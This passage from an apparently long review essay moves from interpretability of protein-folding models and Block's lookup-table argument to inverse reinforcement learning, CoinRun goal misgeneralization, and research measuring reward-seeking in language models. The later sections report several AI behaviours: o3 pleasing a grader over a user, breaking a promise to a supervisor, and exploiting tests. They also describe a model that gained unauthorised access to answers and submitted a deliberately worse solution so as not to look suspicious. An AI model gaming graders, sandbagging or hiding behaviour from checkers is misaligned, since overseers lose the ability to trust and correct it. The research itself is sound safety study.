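where $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are fixed after training. Wherever the researchers overwrote $\mathbf{p}$ with the other protein's activity, the result could only be the other protein's distance map, which was sharper to begin with. They did not pass the altered activity to the part that builds the structure, so the experiment does not show that the predicted fold would change.

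Their conclusion about evolution and physics rests mainly on tests that changed the alignment. Without it, the average TM-score against the experimental structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54, and the internal activity became less organised. Five relatives that shared 30–60% of their sequence with the protein were enough to reproduce most of the prediction made with a full alignment (an average TM-score of 0.88). Ten nearly identical relatives helped very little, and unrelated sequences did not help at all.

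Adding the sequence of even one distant relative markedly improved the predictions. A single relative shows which amino acids have survived a long period of evolution, but it cannot show which positions mutate together. Feldman and Skolnick conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced fold-recognition system, in which a few diverse sequences activate what the network learned about structures in training.

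The results fit that account, but they do not rule out some knowledge of physics. Under Roney and Ovchinnikov's energy-function account, a model would also fail without an alignment, because the alignment supplies the starting point for its search. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to give the model an approximate structure instead of an alignment, as Roney and Ovchinnikov did with AlphaFold 2. Feldman and Skolnick used no such templates.

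### Changing electric charge inside folding models

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that folding models use a physical property. In each of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, they subtracted the average activity for negatively charged amino acids from the average for positively charged ones to get a direction that represents charge.

They then took proteins with two neighbouring helices and shifted the models' internal activity for one helix towards positive charge and for the other towards negative. In real proteins, opposite charges attract and can stabilise a hairpin, a shape in which two strands lie side by side. The intervention produced hairpins in all three models, mostly when applied in the early layers. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge in ESMFold pushed them about 10 Å apart on average. In small proteins,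 the distance changed smoothly with the strength of the intervention.

All three models therefore use charge, and in the direction that electrostatics predicts. They may not be calculating electric forces, because a network could have learned from known structures that oppositely charged amino acids often face each other. The altered structures had low confidence scores, and some contained overlapping atoms or broken chains. The experiments covered only stretches of 12 to 25 amino acids, so they do not show whether charge has the same influence on a protein's overall fold.

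### Comparison with the evidence from behaviour

Evidence from a model's internals often agrees with evidence from its predictions. In AlphaFold 3, for example, mutations that barely changed the predicted structure also barely changed the pair activity. Feldman and Skolnick found a large shift in this activity only when 40% to 70% of the amino acids had changed, the range in which the predicted structure also collapsed. The insensitivity to mutations therefore arises before AlphaFold 3 starts to build the structure.

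A model can also represent a quantity correctly and still fail on altered inputs. Boltz-1 responded when Lu and colleagues changed the charge inside the network, yet it kept ATP in a binding site after Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids that hold it there. Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment keeps the prediction from changing. Both results fit this suggestion, because changing the charge inside the network bypasses the alignment. In AlphaFold 3, a probe can identify each amino acid almost perfectly at every stage, but the predicted structure often stays the same when many of them change.

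None of these internal studies overturned a failure that researchers had found in a model's outputs, because nothing a probe finds can make a wrong prediction correct. But internal evidence can change the explanation for a failure, as it did when a probe recovered much of the force from the orbit transformer's activations.

Researchers could test the explanation for Boltz-1 by mutating the binding site of CDK2, the enzyme in Masters and colleagues' main example, and then strengthening the charge signal inside the network, once with the usual alignment and once without it. If the model moved ATP out of the site only without the alignment, the network's use of charge would be real but too weak to override the evolutionary evidence.

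## What accurate behaviour shows about knowledge and goals

People often infer that a model knows how a system works because it predicts the system accurately. Similarly, they infer that an AI agent has a particular goal because it behaves as if it wants that outcome. Both inferences treat behaviour as evidence of what produces it.

### From accurate prediction to knowledge

Written out in steps, the argument about knowledge is:

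1. The model predicts $X$ accurately, including cases outside its training data.
2. A model can predict $X$ that accurately only if it represents the process that produces $X$.
3. Therefore the model represents that process, and so it knows how $X$ works.

The second premise, that an accurate model must represent the process, is false, because a fitted ellipse predicts a planet's positions as well as Newton's law does. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a model must represent the process if it stays accurate under a wide range of interventions, which is roughly what Richens and Everitt proved. But the first premise must then be that the model is accurate under such interventions, and a good score on ordinary test data no longer supports it.

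The last step also moves from representing a process to knowing how it works, and philosophers disagree about what such knowledge requires. One tradition treats it as an ability. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that someone who knows how to do something can do it well in varied circumstances and need not consult an inner theory first. A marksman who hits the bull's eye once may have been lucky, so Ryle would look at more shots to judge whether he was skilled.

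On this view, a model knows as much as it can reliably do. AlphaFold 3 knows how to place new ligands in Mac1, the coronavirus protein, but not how to tell binders from non-binders. Engineers can use this view because it makes every claim about knowledge testable. However, it most naturally supports the claim that a model knows how to predict $X$, whereas the argument concludes that the model knows how $X$ works. Kepler could predict where Mars would be, but his rule would give the wrong answer for a heavier sun. If knowing how orbits work is an ability, it has to include correctly answering questions about how orbits would change under different conditions.

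### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block argued against the ability view of intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour test of conversation just by searching the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

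Nobody could build this machine. If each of 100 lines had only 1,000 sensible options, the list would contain $10^{300}$ conversations, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block replied that the definition still fails, because if "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", the machine would be intelligent whether or not anyone could build it.

For real networks, the size of the lookup table matters. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues had 109 million parameters and divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. A table with a row for every combination of three positions in a plane would need $7{,}000^6$ rows, or about $10^{23}$. The network must therefore have compressed what it learned, but this is weak evidence for a mechanism because Kepler's ellipse also compresses orbital data without describing the force that produces the orbit. A model can still look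 up some answers when the test cases resemble its training data, as the near-copies in the drug-binding benchmark showed.

Block's machine also raises a problem for altered-input tests. If someone extended a table of orbits to cover every possible mass of the sun, every push to a planet and so on, the table would pass all of these tests. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, an outsider could even reconstruct the causal structure of the solar system from its answers. Someone who equates knowledge with ability should say that the table knows how planets move, while Block would presumably say that only the people who wrote it do. No experiment on the table's answers could settle this. Altered inputs are still informative in practice, because each kind of change multiplies the number of rows a table would need, and a network of fixed size soon can't store them all.

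Those who require the right internal structure have to specify which structure counts. A reasonable requirement is that the network's parts affect each other as the corresponding quantities do in the real system, at least for the questions someone wants to ask. Reading a quantity from the network with a probe is not enough to show this, because a probe can read information that the network never uses. Newton's equations are one structure that would qualify, but physicists can also calculate the same orbits from energies without mentioning force.

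### Evidence that links a model to its subject

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon through a neural network is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many people instead attribute the difficulty to nobody being able to follow the network's calculations.

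Emily Sullivan's "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" discusses a network that classifies skin lesions from photographs. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even though it is opaque. Another network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little independent evidence for the biological link its creators proposed, and the network could have used grooming or the style of the photograph, so its accuracy did little to explain sexual orientation.

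The skin example also raises a difficulty for this view. The medical evidence about lesions was still sound, but it did not apply to what the classifier was doing, which was relying on doctors' ink marks. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made a related objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, arguing that a poor understanding of networks does limit what scientists can understand with them. Sullivan could answer that the ink is another uncertain link. But discovering that the network relies on ink requires examining it, or at least testing it on lesions without ink, so opacity matters more than her main claim suggests.

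Her account does explain why scientists have learned more from some models of modest accuracy than from accurate ones. Chemical features added little accuracy to the reaction-yield model of Żurański and colleagues, but the model gave researchers ideas for what to test, and the understanding came from the laboratory experiments that followed.

### When a learned model and a physics model disagree

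Several of the tests in weather and chemistry treated a physics-based model's output as the correct answer. Disagreement alone does not prove the learned model wrong, because it may have picked up an effect that nobody wrote into the physics-based model's equations. ACE2, for example, reproduced a drying trend in South America that physics-based models missed.

A disagreement with physics counts more against a learned model when the physics is better established. We know without a simulation that two atoms cannot occupy the same place. Theory and physics-based models with different designs both support the rapid growth of small errors in the atmosphere, so its absence from Pangu-Weather is good evidence of a flaw. But Masters and colleagues checked their altered proteins against one simulation method, which has its own errors, so a borderline result from it is not enough to show that a model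 is wrong.

When forecasts of record heat disagree, temperatures recorded at weather stations can often show which forecast was right. No such measurements exist for a change that has never happened, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide with everything else held fixed. The best available standard is then agreement between independently built physics models. If a network was trained on a physics model's output, its agreement with that model is much weaker evidence, because the network may have copied the model's errors.

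### From behaviour to goals

The argument about goals has a similar form:

1. In every situation observed so far, the agent has done what something pursuing $G$ would do.
2. An agent that does this has $G$ as its goal.
3. Therefore the agent has the goal $G$, and will go on pursuing it in new situations.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: given an agent's behaviour, which reward is it maximising? They assumed that the agent acts optimally and that the environment has a finite number of states. If the agent always takes action $a_1$, a reward $R$ fits its behaviour exactly when

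$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

for every other action $a$. Here $P_a$ lists the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect from it. The condition therefore says that taking another action for one step would never lead to better states on average.

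Consider a corridor of three squares, with rewards $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ for standing on each. An agent always walks to the right and then stays at the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition reduces to

$$R_3 \ge R_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3.$$

The rewards $(0, 0, 1)$ satisfy both inequalities, so the agent may value only the last square. The rewards $(1, 2, 3)$ also satisfy them, so it may prefer every square to the one on its left. The rewards $(0, 0, 0)$ satisfy them too, because all actions are equally good when every reward is zero. Ng and Russell pointed out this last problem and suggested ways to choose among the candidates, such as preferring a reward that makes other actions clearly worse than the observed ones. These rules select a convenient candidate, which may not be the true one.

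Changing the environment narrows the set of rewards that could explain an agent's behaviour. If someone walls off the last square, an agent with the rewards $(1, 2, 3)$ will still go to the middle one, while an agent with $(0, 0, 1)$ has no reason to move. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can freely choose the environment's rules needs only a few such experiments to recover the reward as far as is possible in principle. This resembles using interventions to learn a causal model, but it again assumes that the agent acts optimally.

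Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the product of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, or rule for acting:

$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, and many pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing actions produce the same policy. For example, a perfect maximiser of $R$ and a perfect minimiser of $-R$ act alike in every situation. In the corridor, an agent that is rewarded for reaching the last square and always makes the best move walks to the right, and so does an agent that is penalised for reaching it and always makes the worst move. An agent with no preferences could also walk to the right by following a fixed rule.

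Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity cannot rule out the strange pairs, because some of them are about as simple as any pair that fits. For example, turning a maximiser into a minimiser takes only two minus signs. They also argue that the intuitively correct description of a person is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because human reasoning has many particular flaws. An observer therefore has to make an assumption about how rational the agent is, which cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

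Some of this ambiguity is harmless for predicting an agent. The maximiser and the minimiser behave identically in every environment, much as a heavy sun with weak gravity and a light sun with strong gravity produce the same orbits. The difference matters for helping the agent get what it wants, because helping the minimiser would mean keeping it away from the last square. The ambiguity between $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 3)$ affects prediction too, because those two agents behave differently as soon as the corridor changes. An error of this kind makes the argument's last step fail.

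### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2021 by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes the best-known case of such an error, in a video game called CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to get past pits and monsters. During training, it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right. The rest of each level varied, and the agent learned to complete new levels reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran on to the end of the level, and often left the coin behind.

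This failure was narrower than most surrogate failures. The agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, so its skills carried over to the altered levels, and only its apparent goal was wrong. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests rare, the agent collected many more keys than it could use.

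In CoinRun, the shortcut was easy to find and fix. The researchers knew where the coin was, and placing it at random in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The experiment still does not show exactly which goal the agent learned. The agent's behaviour in these runs fits both "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right", and distinguishing them would require testing it on another altered level.

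### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Much of the later training of language models is also reinforcement learning. A program called a grader scores the model's output, for instance by running its code against tests. A model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically.

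Some models write about graders in their reasoning. In one test, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader, and answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model believes, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. The team therefore tried to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changed too.

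They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. These described a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For example, one copy of a model read that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python language) and that users prefer loops. Another copy read the reverse. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

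$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the model uses comprehensions after learning that the grader wants them and the other party does not. If the model used more comprehensions only because the documents mentioned them, the increase would appear in both copies and cancel out.

The parties' wishes must conflict for the test to work. In an earlier version, each set of documents described only one party's wishes. The researchers tried that version on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that a European regulation favoured comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the regulation and started writing comprehensions. The same could happen with a grader, since a model whose goal is to help its users might reasonably take the grader's preference as a clue to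 theirs.

To check the improved test, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

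The researchers then applied the test to versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tasks and three choices of style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps between users, the leadership and a European regulation, which served as a control, changed comparatively little.

Another experiment concerned honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

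| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and the late version's odds rose by a factor of almost 70. Someone who saw only the 9% figure would think the late version was more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

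Later versions may absorb the documents better, which could also explain the rise during training. If o3 cared most about the grader from the start, and roughly equally about the other parties, better absorption would widen the grader's gap and leave the others near zero, as the researchers observed. The promise experiment gives some evidence against this explanation, because the documents clearly affected the early version too. It broke its promise much less often after reading either set, presumably because both made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences between the documents that favour one party for unrelated reasons, and that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

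Even a perfect version of this test would not show which of several goals a model has. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and the test deliberately does not distinguish these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several similar things a model might care about, and that some of the others are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Two models that care about different things on this list could behave the same way whenever a grader is present but differently when it is absent.

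### Why varied training may not help

Moving the coin in some training levels worked because it made running to the right a losing strategy. New training environments do not penalise reward-seeking in this way, because each comes with its own grader, and a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well in all of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training can remove reward-seeking.

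*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

The basic logic resembles natural selection. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts at a task and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 50% of the others. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share rises to $0.2 \times 0.6 / 0.52 \approx 23\%$ after one round and to 61% after ten. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the general rule. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $s$ is

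$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, r)}{\bar{r}},$$

where $r$ is the reward of an attempt, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and the covariance measures how strongly trait and reward go together. For the example, this is $0.016/0.52 \approx 0.03$.

The equation has no term for whether the trait causes the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and an unrelated trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely matching the equation's predictions. This is how a confounder can shape a model's behaviour, much as a hospital's metal token can influence a model's diagnosis.

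A trait that never appears cannot spread, however useful it would be. A rare one spreads slowly at first. If the model in the example had started by thinking about the grader in 0.1% of its attempts, the share would be only 0.6% after ten rounds. The outcome therefore depends on the model's habits before this training begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this dependence with its own simple model. The dependence is a form of underspecification, as in the simulated epidemic whose forecast depended on where the parameter search started.

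Variety matters because the training attempts are divided among the environments. If 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 100 attempts. With 500 environments, it gets at most two. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, expresses this idea in equations in which the model can either think about reward or use skills specific to each environment. When training is varied enough, thinking about reward comes to dominate even if it was rare at first. *Physics of RL* also covers the other extreme, in which a model could memorise a table of good actions for every environment without representing reward at all. Such a model would be another version of Block's machine.

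These equations assume that thinking about reward helps on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do. Readers of the essay questioned both the setup and the conclusion. A model can know that a grader rewards working code without knowing how to write it, so a reward-seeking model may need all the specific skills anyway. Arithmetic also works in many environments without being reward-seeking.

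Like reward-seeking, doing what the user intends is a general strategy. If graders rewarded exactly that, varied training would favour both equally, and which one a model adopted would depend on which it found first or learned more easily. Reward-seeking gains a systematic advantage only where a grader makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, such as accepting code that passes the tests without solving the problem. On this reading, the prediction gives developers a reason to improve their graders but not to train on fewer environments.

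### Which lessons carry over from surrogates

Weather models and protein predictors can make wrong predictions, but they have no aims of their own in the relevant sense. The same method still helps when studying goals. A high score on familiar cases cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same results there, so researchers have to find a case where the predictions differ. Højmark and colleagues did this for graders and users. Pfungst did it for Hans, who was also responding to the person judging him, by using questioners who did not know the answer.

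Controls carry over as well. The European regulation and the models with known loyalties served the same purpose as random chemical features or an untrained network, by showing what a measurement looks like when the suspected cause is absent or known. Intervening on a network's internals also carries over. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. Steering the model's activity against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model evidently uses that representation.

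The right answer is much harder to specify for a language model than for a model of planetary orbits. Newton's law takes one line, and a researcher can use it to compute exactly where a planet should be after the sun loses half its mass. Nobody can write down in full what a language model's users want, and a grader only approximates it. ERA5 also only approximates the real atmosphere, but meteorologists can compare it with instrument readings. Developers have to rely on people's judgment to find a grader's errors. That judgment is slow, and a capable model may learn to satisfy it with work that only looks correct.

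A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Language models sometimes respond differently because a prompt looks like a test, which AlphaFold 3 does not do when given a mutated protein. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict between grader and user openly in a prompt, one model treated the grader's preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another chose the users on the grounds that graders would reward this. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

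The team put its invented facts into training documents to get around this problem, and found no clear sign in the models' reasoning that they doubted those facts. The method may not keep working. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether it works partly because developers do not yet use such tests in training, so models have had no reason to learn to distrust such documents.

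Developers may be unable to test directly how an agent behaves when nobody is checking, because they can only run tests that somebody checks and hope that the agent cannot tell. By contrast, a researcher who wants to know how an orbit network would handle a lighter sun can simulate one. An internal difference that never affects a surrogate's predictions hardly matters, but one that never shows up in an agent's tests might still matter a great deal, because the tests may systematically leave out the situations in which it would show.

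Højmark and colleagues recommend testing successive versions of a model for reward-seeking during training. An early version may be less aware of being tested, and a trend over several versions can reveal a change that no single score would. The comparison between the early and late versions of o3 required access to both, and outside researchers usually have access only to the finished model.
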